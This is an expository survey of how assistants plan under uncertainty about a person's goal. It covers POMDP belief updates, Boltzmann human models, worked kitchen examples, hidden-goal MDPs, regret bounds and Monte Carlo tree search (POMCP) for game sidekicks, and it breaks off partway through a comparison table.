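# Acting on uncertain beliefs about what a person wants: planning, tree search and learned priors

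## Helping someone whose goal you cannot see

A robot or computer program that helps a person usually has to act before it is certain what the person wants. It can see what the person does but not the goal behind it. In one family of solutions, the assistant keeps a probability distribution over the possible goals, updates it whenever the person acts, and chooses the action with the best expected result under that distribution.

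People infer each other's goals every day. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, or have changed her mind about where she is going, or have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Unlike an onlooker, an assistant has to decide what to do while several of these explanations are still plausible.

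### The decision problem

The usual model of a decision that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The process is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

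A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value at a state is the total reward an agent can expect from following it from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and to 0.84 if it takes 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Under both interpretations, later rewards count for less, which matters for an assistant deciding whether to watch a little longer. A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a first and behaving well afterwards.

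An agent in an MDP always sees the state, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it receives observations instead. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot lost in an office building, nearly sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh.

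An assistant may know where everything in the room is but not know the person's reward parameters, θ, which determine what the person wants. Formally, the state becomes a pair (s, θ), with s visible and θ hidden, and the reward becomes R(s, a; θ). The assistant then knows the reward function but cannot observe one of its arguments. Murphy describes this as treating the reward function as an unknown part of the environment, and concludes that an agent with a probability distribution over it has a reason to find out more, for instance by asking.

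### The belief and why it is enough

The belief b is the assistant's probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe, given all it has seen. Kaelbling and colleagues say that storing only the most likely hypothesis can work in some cases but not in general, because an agent that does not track its uncertainty cannot tell when to stop and ask for directions.

After each action and observation the agent computes a new belief:

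b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum, now over the old states s, pushes the old belief through the dynamics of the world. The factor O then favours the states that made the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add to one. For preferences the formula gets much simpler. If θ stays the same from one step to the next, there is nothing to push through the dynamics. The physical effects of actions do not depend on θ, so they cancel. The informative observation is the human's own action, a_H, and what remains is Bayes' rule in its plainest form:

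b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) b(θ)

The new belief in a goal is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability that a person with that goal would do what this person just did.

The belief is also a complete summary of the past, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. Given the visible situation, the assistant needs nothing else from its history to update the belief as new events occur or to calculate the expected reward of any plan. Two assistants with different histories but the same belief in the same visible situation therefore have identical prospects. They have no reason to behave differently, and neither would gain by rereading its records.

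The belief can therefore serve as the state in a new, fully visible MDP, whose reward is the average of R(s, a; θ) under the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this doesn't reward the agent for wishful thinking, because the agent has computed its belief from a correct model, so the average is the reward it can really expect. Their argument depends on the model being correct. Planning in this new MDP is called belief-space planning, and exact solutions are out of reach for all but small problems.

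### Reading a goal from an action

Everything now turns on P(a_H | s, θ), the human model. It has to allow for mistakes. If the assistant assumed that people always take the best action for their goal, a single slip would rule out the true θ for good. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially likelier:

P(a_H | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a_H; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

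where the sum runs over all the actions the person could have taken. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely and behaviour carries no information about the goal; as β grows without limit the person always takes the best action. Only the product of β and the values matters, so a β means nothing until one knows the scale of the rewards.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form by assuming only that a person's reward is, on average, within some margin ε of the best achievable. The distribution over choices that assumes nothing further is the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin means a lower β. They also define "choice" broadly. When someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to leave it running, so the robot can treat the event as a choice between stopping here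 and finishing what it was about to do, and update its belief about what the person wants. Corrections, spoken instructions and demonstrations can be treated the same way once one specifies the alternatives.

An action is evidence about a person's goal only to the extent that its probability differs between goals. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a figure moving through a small maze with three marked goals, and paused each one to ask where the figure was heading. While the path was a shortest route to two of the goals, people rated those two about equally likely. When the wall in the maze had a gap and the figure walked round the wall anyway, ratings for the goal just behind it dropped early, since a figure heading for that goal would have gone through the gap. The model that best matched these ratings used β = 2.0 and let the figure change its goal along the way.

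The best-fitting β can vary by task. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) fitted a Boltzmann model to people's goal inferences in two puzzle domains and got 2.0 in one and 0.125, the lowest value it tried, in the other. Yet reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs, usually uses the two-option version of the formula with a fixed β, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Setting β too high is worse than setting it too low, since *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found overestimates particularly harmful to reward inference.

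Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways, such as loss aversion or anchoring, which random noise does not describe. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, however, reports that a Boltzmann model with a learned β approximates many known biases well enough to improve the inference.

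Noise in a person's choices can also help reveal what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) constructs a case in which a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about θ, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals it completely. Someone who never errs takes the better option whether it is better by a little or by a lot. Someone who errs more when less is at stake reveals how much the difference matters by how often they err.

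### The two-goal example

Suppose a person in a kitchen is about to make either bread or soup. They have chosen bread on six out of ten past evenings, so the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to bread and 0.4 to soup. It can start on either dish, gaining 10 points if it chooses the right one and losing 10 for wasted ingredients and a spoiled evening if it chooses the wrong one. Or it can lose 1 point by waiting one step to see what the person reaches for. The person reaches for the ingredient that matches their true goal (flour for bread, stock for soup) with probability 0.9, and for the other ingredient with probability 0.1.

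Acting now, the best the assistant can do is start the bread, which is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the assistant waits, it sees the person reach for flour with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. By Bayes' rule, its belief in bread is then 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. The person reaches for stock with probability 0.42, which raises the belief in soup to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. The assistant is less sure after seeing stock than after seeing flour because the prior favored bread.

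| The person reaches for | Probability | Belief in bread | Belief in soup | Best action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.07 | Start the bread | 8.62 |
| Stock | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Start the soup | 7.14 |

Weighting the two rewards by their probabilities gives 0.58 × 8.62 + 0.42 × 7.14 = 8. A quicker calculation gives the same number. The assistant follows whichever ingredient appears and is right nine times in ten, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The delay reduces this by 1, so waiting is worth 7, compared with 2 for acting at once.

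The value of information is the increase in expected reward from making the observation, before subtracting any reward lost by making it. Here it is 8 − 2 = 6, all of which comes from the second row of the table. If flour appears, the assistant starts the bread, as it would have done anyway. If stock appears, it switches, which raises its expected reward from −7.14 to 7.14. This gain of 14.28 occurs 42 per cent of the time, so it adds 6 to the expected reward overall. An observation that could not change the decision would have no value, even if it made the assistant much more certain of the person's goal.

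The 0.9 can be written as a Boltzmann probability. With two options, the chance of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value between them, and this equals 0.9 when βΔ is about 2.2. If β is halved, the person reaches for the right ingredient only three times in four, and waiting is worth 4. At β = 0 the assistant learns nothing from the reach, and waiting is worth 1, less than acting at once. The right decision therefore depends on the model of the human, even when the kitchen and the rewards stay the same.

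### Hedging, gathering information and committing

Committing means acting as though the most likely goal were the true one. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot watches which task a person is walking towards, updates its belief with a Boltzmann model, and takes the most probable task as the person's intent. This rule ignores how much more probable that task is than the others. In the kitchen example, committing when the belief in one goal is 0.6 scores 5 points less on average than waiting. If only one look is available, committing is better once that belief passes 0.85, because acting then scores more on average than the 7 points expected from waiting.

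Gathering information means giving up something now to choose better later. Waiting is the purest case, and asking a question is another, but the formalism has no separate category for such actions. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that nearly everything an agent does both changes the world and gives it information. An assistant that sets out a mixing bowl has helped a little if the goal is bread, and it will also see whether the person pushes the bowl aside.

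To hedge is to choose an action that is tolerable under every goal that is still plausible. We can add a hedge to the kitchen example by letting the assistant clear the counter and boil water, which is worth 4 whichever dish the person is making. This is better than committing to a dish, worth 2, but worse than waiting, worth 7. If the person is more erratic and reaches for the right ingredient only 70 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3.84, even with the option to hedge afterwards if stock appears, so the assistant does better to clear the counter straight away. Hedging is most useful when information is unreliable or hard to get, but the assistant learns nothing about the goal by hedging unless the person's reaction is informative.

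Whether the assistant should keep looking depends on how many looks remain. Suppose the person has reached for stock, which puts the belief in soup at 0.86. If one more look is available at the same penalty, looking is worth 7 and acting is worth 7.14, so the assistant should act. If two more are available, looking is worth 8.07, because if flour appears next the assistant can look once more instead of guessing. (Flour after stock returns the belief in bread to exactly 0.6, as if the assistant had seen neither. The belief is a sufficient summary of the observations, so the assistant needs no other record of them.) A planner that plans one step ahead would therefore act, while one that plans two steps ahead would look again, even though both have the same belief and the same model of the person.

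The penalty for a mistake also matters. Kaelbling and colleagues use a harsher version of the same structure. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and is right 85 per cent of the time. At even odds, opening a door yields −45 on average. One growl raises the agent's belief that the tiger is behind that door to 0.85, which is not enough to justify opening the other. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger from one side two more times than from the other. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the required lead rises to five.

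A person who knows that the assistant is watching may reach for the flour early, or hold it up, to make their goal clear. Capturing this requires a model with two players, unlike the tiger problem, where the tiger does not respond to being listened to.

### Prior beliefs and learned priors

The word "prior" has two easily confused uses in this field. A prior belief about the person is the distribution over θ before the assistant has observed anything, such as the 0.6 and 0.4 in the kitchen. Bayes' rule uses it once, at the start, and the person's actions gradually outweigh it.

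A learned prior is a guess made by a neural network trained on many earlier episodes. Given a situation, the network estimates which actions are good (a policy) or how much reward is still to come (a value). In the kitchen, it might put 80 per cent of its weight on waiting, 15 on starting the bread and 5 on starting the soup, and estimate the remaining reward at 6.5. These figures concern what to do, and none of them is the probability that the person wants bread. When a planner cannot work through every possible future, it can save computation by using the network's guesses to choose which ones to examine.

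Only evidence from the person can correct a bad prior belief about their goal, however much computation the assistant does. If the assistant gave the true goal a probability of zero at the outset, even evidence can't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero. A bad learned prior sends the planner down unpromising branches, but more computation can often make up for this, provided that the planner's model of the world and of the person is sound. An assistant can therefore hold an accurate belief about what someone wants and still act badly, because the network that guides its planning was trained in other settings.

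## Assistance as a decision problem with a hidden goal (2002 to 2014)

An assistant can learn what someone wants by asking, but every question takes time and effort to answer. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated the choice of questions as a planning problem. In his formulation, a program must make one decision for a user, such as which bids to enter in four auctions. It is given the probability that each decision leads to each outcome, but not how much the user values the outcomes.

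### Questions as actions with a cost

The hidden state is the user's utility function u, which gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and corresponds to θ. The program maintains a belief P over the possible functions. It can ask whether the user would prefer a given outcome for sure or a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. Choosing the sure outcome suggests that its value is at least l. Users sometimes answer wrongly, so the program updates P by Bayes' rule instead of treating the answer as fact.

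A question q has a cost c(q) and changes nothing except the belief, while a decision d ends the interaction. The value of holding belief P is therefore the larger of two quantities:

V(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }

Here EU(d, P) is the expected utility of making decision d now, the sum runs over the possible answers r, and P_r is the belief after answer r. Because V also appears on the right-hand side, the value of a question includes the value of any questions that may follow it.

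A simpler program would look only one question ahead. It would ask the question that most improved its decision if it had to decide right after the answer, and stop when no question improved the decision enough to justify asking it. Boutilier constructs a case in which this fails. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user values highly. Each pair has a corresponding decision that yields one of its two outcomes at even odds, and a seventh decision yields a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

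At the start, each of the six gambles is worth 0.35. If the program asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it, two pairs remain possible and the best gamble is worth 0.725, slightly less than the safe option. If the user dislikes it, the best gamble is worth 0.5. No single answer can change the decision, so the simpler program asks nothing and takes the safe outcome. But two or three questions are always enough to identify the pair. Asking them is worth about 0.90 with Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, ignoring wrong answers and discounting.

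Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question in advance, because utilities and gambles both vary continuously and he could not solve the full problem exactly. The program could then choose a question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was loose enough that the program sometimes looped or asked nonsensical questions. All the tests were simulations.

### The hidden-goal MDP

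Boutilier's user only answers questions, but someone cooking or looking for a file also takes actions, which the assistant can use as evidence without asking anything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) describes an early assistant of this kind, which prompted people through washing their hands. Professional caregivers judged its policies useful. The goal was always the same, but the assistant had to estimate how responsive the person was to prompts.

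*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) treats the person's goal as the hidden part of the decision problem. A longer paper with the same title (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) develops the model further. Their model, a hidden-goal MDP, has visible world states, a finite set G of possible goals, one set of actions for the person and another for the assistant, starting distributions over states and goals, and transition and reward functions that may depend on the goal. It also includes the person's policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability that the person takes action a in state s when the goal is g. The policy need not be good, but it can depend only on the present state and the goal.

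Each episode begins with a goal drawn at random, which then stays fixed. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant can usually pass. Since they share this goal, the assistant tries to maximise the person's total reward. The problem can also be pictured as |G| ordinary MDPs with the same states, one for each possible goal, where the assistant can't see which one it is in.

The policy π is the human model. After each of the person's actions, the assistant uses π to update its belief about the goal, P(g | history), by Bayes' rule. If the assistant can see only that the state changed from s to s′, it replaces π(a | s, g) with Σ π(a | s, g) T(s, a, s′), summed over the actions the person might have taken.

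A new assistant has not yet seen enough of its user to know π. Fern and colleagues work out how good each action would be for a person without help, and use a Boltzmann distribution over those values as a first guess. The guess counts as a fixed number of imaginary observations, to which the assistant adds real ones after each episode. Suppose it counts as ten and gives an action a probability of 0.8. If the person then faces the same state and goal ten times and never takes that action, the estimate falls to 8 out of 20, or 0.4. The assistant can learn a user's habits this way, but the designer has to supply the list of possible goals.

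### How the assistant chooses

For any one goal, the assistant can solve an ordinary MDP to find Q_g(s, a), the value of its action a if the goal is g and it helps as well as possible afterwards. It then averages over its belief and takes the action with the highest score:

H(s, a) = Σ P(g | history) Q_g(s, a)

This rule, known as QMDP, can overvalue waiting. Each Q_g is the value for an assistant that knows the goal, so the rule scores each action as if the assistant will know the goal for certain one step later. In the earlier kitchen example, waiting scores −1 + 10 = 9, although its true value is 7. After the person reaches for flour, starting the bread scores 8.62 and waiting still scores 9, so the assistant waits again when it would do better to start. It starts a dish only once its belief in that dish passes 0.95.

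A variant called policy rollout replaces Q_g with a simulation in which the assistant takes one action and the person finishes the task alone. An assistant using rollout has more reason to act at once, because it plans as though that action were its last chance to help.

Fern and colleagues argue that such rules should often be good enough. People tend to reveal their goal by pursuing it, even if the assistant does nothing, so the assistant seldom has to act just to learn more. They also describe a way to look further ahead, in which the assistant samples possible goals, the person's replies and the resulting beliefs to a fixed depth, then applies a short-sighted rule at the end of each branch. Computation grows exponentially with the depth, a problem that later tree-search planners addressed.

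### Why optimal help is hard to compute

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that this problem is no easier in the worst case than a general POMDP, although its hidden part is small and never changes. Deciding whether some policy for the assistant achieves at least a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when every action's effect is deterministic.

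PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Known methods for them take exponential time in the worst case, so a faster computer only helps with slightly larger problems.

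The proof turns a logical puzzle into an assistance problem. In the puzzle, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula made of many clauses. One player tries to make every clause true, and the question is whether that player can succeed whatever the other does. In the assistance version, the assistant takes that player's role. The person sets the other variables by tossing a coin, and has secretly picked one clause as the goal. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if that clause is true at the end. Because it doesn't know which clause was picked, it can be certain of the reward only if it can make every clause true for every sequence of coin tosses, which is the question in the original puzzle.

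The difficulty comes from the person, who acts at random and whose actions give no information about the goal until it is too late to use it. Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological compared with those likely to arise in practice. Their theorem rules out a method that is fast for every conceivable user (unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved quickly), but it doesn't show that helping an ordinary, purposeful person is hard.

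### When unhelpful actions are easy to ignore

Fern and Tadepalli therefore defined a narrower problem, the helper-action MDP. Each action the person could take has a matching helper action, such as opening the door they would need next. If the helper action suits the person's goal, they accept it and the assistant earns 1 point. Otherwise, they do what they would have done anyway and neither loses anything. This assumes that the person is competent alone, always recognises useful help, and is never harmed by the wrong help.

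Exact planning remains PSPACE-complete if the world is random, yet a simple policy does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that the person's behaviour has not ruled out and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. The policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with an assistant that knows the goal. That assistant would have every offer accepted, so the regret equals the number of offers the person rejects.

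Each rejection at least halves the prior probability of the goals still on the list. If the offer suited half of that probability or more, the rejection eliminates all of those goals, because a person with any of them would have accepted. If it suited less than half, then so did whatever the person did instead, since otherwise the assistant would have offered that. Only goals that fit the person's actual choice survive. After n rejections the remaining probability is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g is always still on the list, so its prior probability p(g) cannot exceed 2⁻ⁿ, and n is at most log₂(1/p(g)). Averaging over goals gives the bound:

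expected regret ≤ Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior belief, a measure in bits of how uncertain the assistant is at the start. With eight equally likely goals, it is 3 bits. Over an episode of 100 offers, the simple policy earns at least 97 points, and no assistant could earn more than 100. The gap is at most 3 points however long the episode lasts.

If the prior belief is wrong, the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true distribution of goals is from the assumed one. An assistant that knows nothing about the distribution can treat all goals as equally likely and will make at most log₂|G| rejected offers in any episode. No policy can do much better in general, because there are problems in which every assistant makes at least half that many on average. If the person has only one acceptable action for each state and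 goal, the short-sighted policy is exactly optimal, because the assistant's offers then have no effect on what the person does next and it can't learn more by offering something else.

### Experiments with people and with recorded requests

Fern and colleagues tested the approach on 12 computer science graduate students, who each played two games in one session. In the "doorman" game, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and has to open a door before each move. The assistant may open one door after each of the player's actions. In the kitchen game, the player cooks one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves. The assistant can fetch, mix and heat but not pour, because the researchers judged pouring irreversible.

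| Game and method | Fewest actions without help | Player's actions with the assistant | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman, QMDP with a fixed model of the player | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen, rollout with a fixed model of the player | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen, QMDP with a fixed model of the player | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The figures without help are calculated minimum numbers of actions, and no players did the tasks unaided. People who wander would have needed more actions, so the savings are probably understated. In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

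In the kitchen, the QMDP assistant held back until it was nearly sure of the dish, while the rollout assistant stepped in sooner. Fern and colleagues wrote in 2007 that they were still trying to understand why. A likely explanation is that QMDP overvalues waiting, as described above. The kitchen is also the better test of short-sighted help, because the player could not simply ignore what the assistant did, so the regret bound does not apply.

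Searching further ahead helped little. In simulated doorman games, the deepest search raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent but took 2.6 seconds per action instead of 0.03. In simulated kitchen games, it made no significant difference. The doorman gain may be overstated, because the simulated players followed the same model that the assistant used for planning.

The desktop test used 810 recorded requests to open or save a file in one of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions whenever the user went elsewhere. The user was simulated and took a suggestion whenever it shortened the path. Requests took an average of 1.23 clicks, about 10 per cent fewer than the 1.37 with an existing prediction program. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), a short follow-up to the group's first work on the model, reports that no request took more than six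 clicks with revised suggestions, although the older program opened exactly the right folder more often.

Bao and Dietterich (2010), in *FolderPredictor*, tested that older program with real users. They installed it on the computers of two professors and two graduate students for between 4 and 12 months, and calculated that it cut clicks by 49.9 per cent compared with the Windows default. The program learned which folders went with which task and made a single prediction per request, without planning over a hidden goal. Most of the saving in folder navigation therefore came from good prediction, and planning added a smaller amount in simulation.

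### Where short-sighted help fails

By 2014 the proofs and the experiments both supported the view that when a competent person is visibly pursuing a goal, an assistant can track its belief about that goal carefully and do very little planning. The games suited this view because players could see everything, knew their own goals, and revealed them within a few moves.

QMDP fails when the assistant must give up reward to get information. Suppose that in the kitchen example the person's reaching reveals nothing, but the assistant can lose 2 points to ask which dish they want. Asking is worth 8, far more than guessing. QMDP scores asking at 8 and waiting at 9, so the assistant waits. It learns nothing by waiting, so the scores stay the same at every step and it never asks. Fern and colleagues left questions out of their experiments and expected a small amount of lookahead to handle them. One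 step of lookahead would not be enough in Boutilier's ring, where the first answer is useful only in combination with the second.

Another problem is that the regret bound counts rejected offers but not the harm they cause. Three rejected offers matter little when the person can walk past an open door, but pouring one wrong ingredient could ruin dinner. The bound therefore gives the assistant no reason to wait until the goal is clearer.

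The human model can also be too simple. The 2006 follow-up describes a cook who opens one cupboard after another because they don't know where an ingredient is. An assistant that assumes the cook knows will wrongly treat each opened door as evidence about the dish. To interpret the search correctly, it would have to track what the cook believes as well as their goal, which makes the planning problem much larger. The kitchen game already had about 140,000 states, too many to solve again after each episode. Fern and colleagues also assume that the person acts without considering the assistant, an assumption that the later game formulation drops. They list forgotten goals and changes of mind among the things a practical system would have to handle.

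## Tree search over beliefs about intentions (2010 to 2018)

By 2010 an assistant could track its belief about a person's goal, but it could rarely plan more than a few moves ahead, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of moves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which had recently improved computer play at Go, addresses this by spending most of its time on the futures that look most promising. Researchers soon adapted it to problems with hidden information, and then to assistants that don't know what their human partner is trying to do.

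### How Monte Carlo tree search works

MCTS estimates how good an action is by simulating many possible futures that begin with it and averaging the results. All it needs is a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state and a reward. The planner stores what it learns in a tree, with the present state at the root. For each state s in the tree and each action a, it records N(s, a), the number of simulations that took that action there, and Q(s, a), the average total reward that followed. Each simulation has four steps:

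1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner chooses actions using the averages and counts so far, until the simulation reaches a state that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that state to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays on from there with a simple rule, often random moves, until the episode ends or further rewards are too heavily discounted to matter.
4. Backup: it totals the rewards and updates the count and the average for every action that the simulation took inside the tree.

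The selection step has to balance actions that have done well so far against actions that the planner has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each choice as a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. Their rule, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to the state. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials, and the constant c sets its size. Suppose the planner has run 100 simulations through a state, 90 with an action that averages 6 and 10 with an action that averages 5. With c = 1 the scores are 6.23 and 5.68, so the planner tries the better-looking action again. With c = 5 they are 7.13 and 8.39, so it goes back to the neglected one. A sensible c therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

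Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of simulations grows. The planner can also stop at any time and take the action that looks best so far. (Later systems add a neural network's guesses to the selection rule, in a variant called PUCT.)

### Searching without knowing the state

An assistant that doesn't know the person's goal can't start its simulations from the true state. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) addressed this with an algorithm called POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). Before each simulation, the planner draws a possible state at random from its belief and runs the simulation as if that state were true. In the earlier kitchen example, it would draw soup as the goal 40 per cent of the time and simulate a person who wants soup.

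POMCP builds a single tree of histories, in which each node represents a sequence of actions and observations, such as "waited, saw the person reach for flour". Simulations with different goals share a node whenever they produce the same history, so the planner has to find one action that does well on average across all of them. If it built a separate tree for each goal, it would plan to start the bread in one tree and the soup in the other, before it could tell which goal was real.

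The sharing also lets the planner update its belief by counting simulations instead of calculating Bayes' rule. Suppose 1,000 simulations begin with the assistant waiting. In about 600 the person wants bread, and in 540 of those they reach for flour. In the other 400 the person wants soup, and in 40 of those they reach for flour by mistake. The node for "waited, saw flour" receives about 580 simulations, of which 93 per cent have bread as the goal. This matches the belief that Bayes' rule gave earlier. The method works because the planner chooses its actions from the history alone, so its choices don't favour one goal over another.

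Exact methods work with beliefs directly. If there are n hidden states, a belief is a list of n probabilities. There are infinitely many such lists, and updating one can take about n² multiplications. POMCP never calculates a belief inside the tree, and it visits only the histories that its simulations produce, but it repeats work when different histories lead to the same belief. In the kitchen, "flour, then stock" and "stock, then flour" lead to the same belief, but they have separate nodes and the planner has to explore both.

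Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's value estimates converge to the optimal values for any problem with a finite horizon, if the belief at the root is correct and c is suitable. Convergence may take an impractical number of simulations, so the proof is consistent with Fern and Tadepalli's hardness result.

The tests involved no human partner, but some had very large state spaces. In a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, where the player senses only nearby walls, food and ghosts, POMCP averaged 260 points without specialist knowledge of the game. A planner that ran simulations from the same kind of sampled belief but built no tree scored 130. In Battleship, with about 10¹⁸ states, the tree helped only slightly, because the moves differed little in value and the outcomes varied a lot.

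### How particles run out

After the assistant acts and sees what the person does, it needs a new belief to sample from. POMCP stores the belief as a collection of sample states, known as particles. If 930 of 1,000 particles have bread as the goal, the belief in bread is 0.93. To update the collection, the planner picks a particle at random and runs it through the simulator with the action the assistant took. It keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one, and repeats this until it has enough new particles. This is a simple kind of particle filter. The planner can also reuse states that the search already stored at the matching node of the tree.

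A filter of this kind can lose the true goal by accident. Suppose the assistant gives the true goal a probability of 0.001 and keeps 500 particles. The chance that none of them has the true goal is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. If goals never change, the simulator only copies the goals it starts with, so a lost goal cannot return however much evidence the person provides, just as if its prior probability had been zero.

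The assistant may not notice the loss, because everything the person does might be consistent with the surviving particles if it is treated as a run of mistakes in pursuit of some other goal. In a more obvious failure, no simulated observation matches the real one, and the planner has no particles left to sample from.

Silver and Veness reduced the risk by adding altered copies of existing particles after every move. In Battleship, they swapped the positions of two ships and kept the new arrangement if it was legal. An assistant could give a few particles a new goal at random. If there are only a few possible goals, it could also store an exact probability for each and use sampling only for the search. Particles are more useful when the hidden state includes many things besides the goal, or when the designer has a simulator of the person but no formula for the probability of each action.

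### A sidekick for a game of chase

*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2012) applies this kind of planning to computer-controlled sidekicks in cooperative video games. Their sidekick is uncertain about the human player's intention, and its plans can include asking a question or waiting for the player to reveal more. *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (Macindoe, 2013) develops the approach further and tests it in three games, all with simulated players.

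In the main game, Cops and Robbers, the player and the sidekick chase robbers through a maze and have to corner one together. The sidekick can see every position but does not know which robber the player is after. Some doors open in only one direction, so a sidekick that guesses wrong may cut itself off from the chase. The sidekick can use its turn to ask the player which robber they are chasing.

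POMCP needs a human model that can play the person's part in a simulation. Macindoe built two:

- In the decision-theoretic model, the player expects perfect cooperation. For each robber, Macindoe solved the game as though a single controller moved both characters, then took the player's half of the solution and added Boltzmann noise.
- In the heuristic model, the player takes the shortest path to their chosen robber 90 per cent of the time and moves at random otherwise.

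In both models, the player picks a new target at random with probability 0.1 on each turn. This also helps the particle filter, because a robber who is no longer the target in any particle can become one again when a simulated player changes target. Macindoe's planner ran out of particles in fewer than five cases across all the trials.

One reason to use tree search was that it could handle larger maps. Exact methods have to store a value for every combination of positions. The largest map that Macindoe's exact solver could handle had 56⁵ states (about 550 million), and it could do so only by considering one target at a time, which reduced the number to 56³ (about 176,000). POMCP also ran on a map with 339⁵ states (more than 4 trillion). On the large maps, its scores improved with the logarithm of the number of simulations until they levelled off, so each further gain took several times as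 much computation.

Another reason was that a game can hide more than the player's intention. In Hidden Gold, two pirates search for treasure, and each sees a glitter only when close to it. The sidekick has to consider what the player has probably seen as well as where they mean to look next. Macindoe could not build a QMDP sidekick for this game. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) describes a later planner with a similar difficulty. It needs a joint belief over the other agent's type, what that agent has experienced and the state of the world, and the space of such beliefs grows exponentially.

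### Why QMDP gives no credit for information

Macindoe's main point of comparison was QMDP, the shortcut that Fern and colleagues had used, which averages an action's value over the possible goals.

Suppose a sidekick is standing between two one-way doors. The player is after a robber behind one of them. Each door is equally likely, and the player's movements don't yet show which it is. Going through the right door earns 10 points and going through the wrong one loses 10. Waiting for a turn loses 1 point. Asking the player loses 2, because the sidekick also has to wait for the reply. The player's answer is right 90 per cent of the time.

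| Action | QMDP score | True value if answers are 90% reliable | True value if answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 9 | 5 | −1 |
| Ask | 8 | 6 | −2 |

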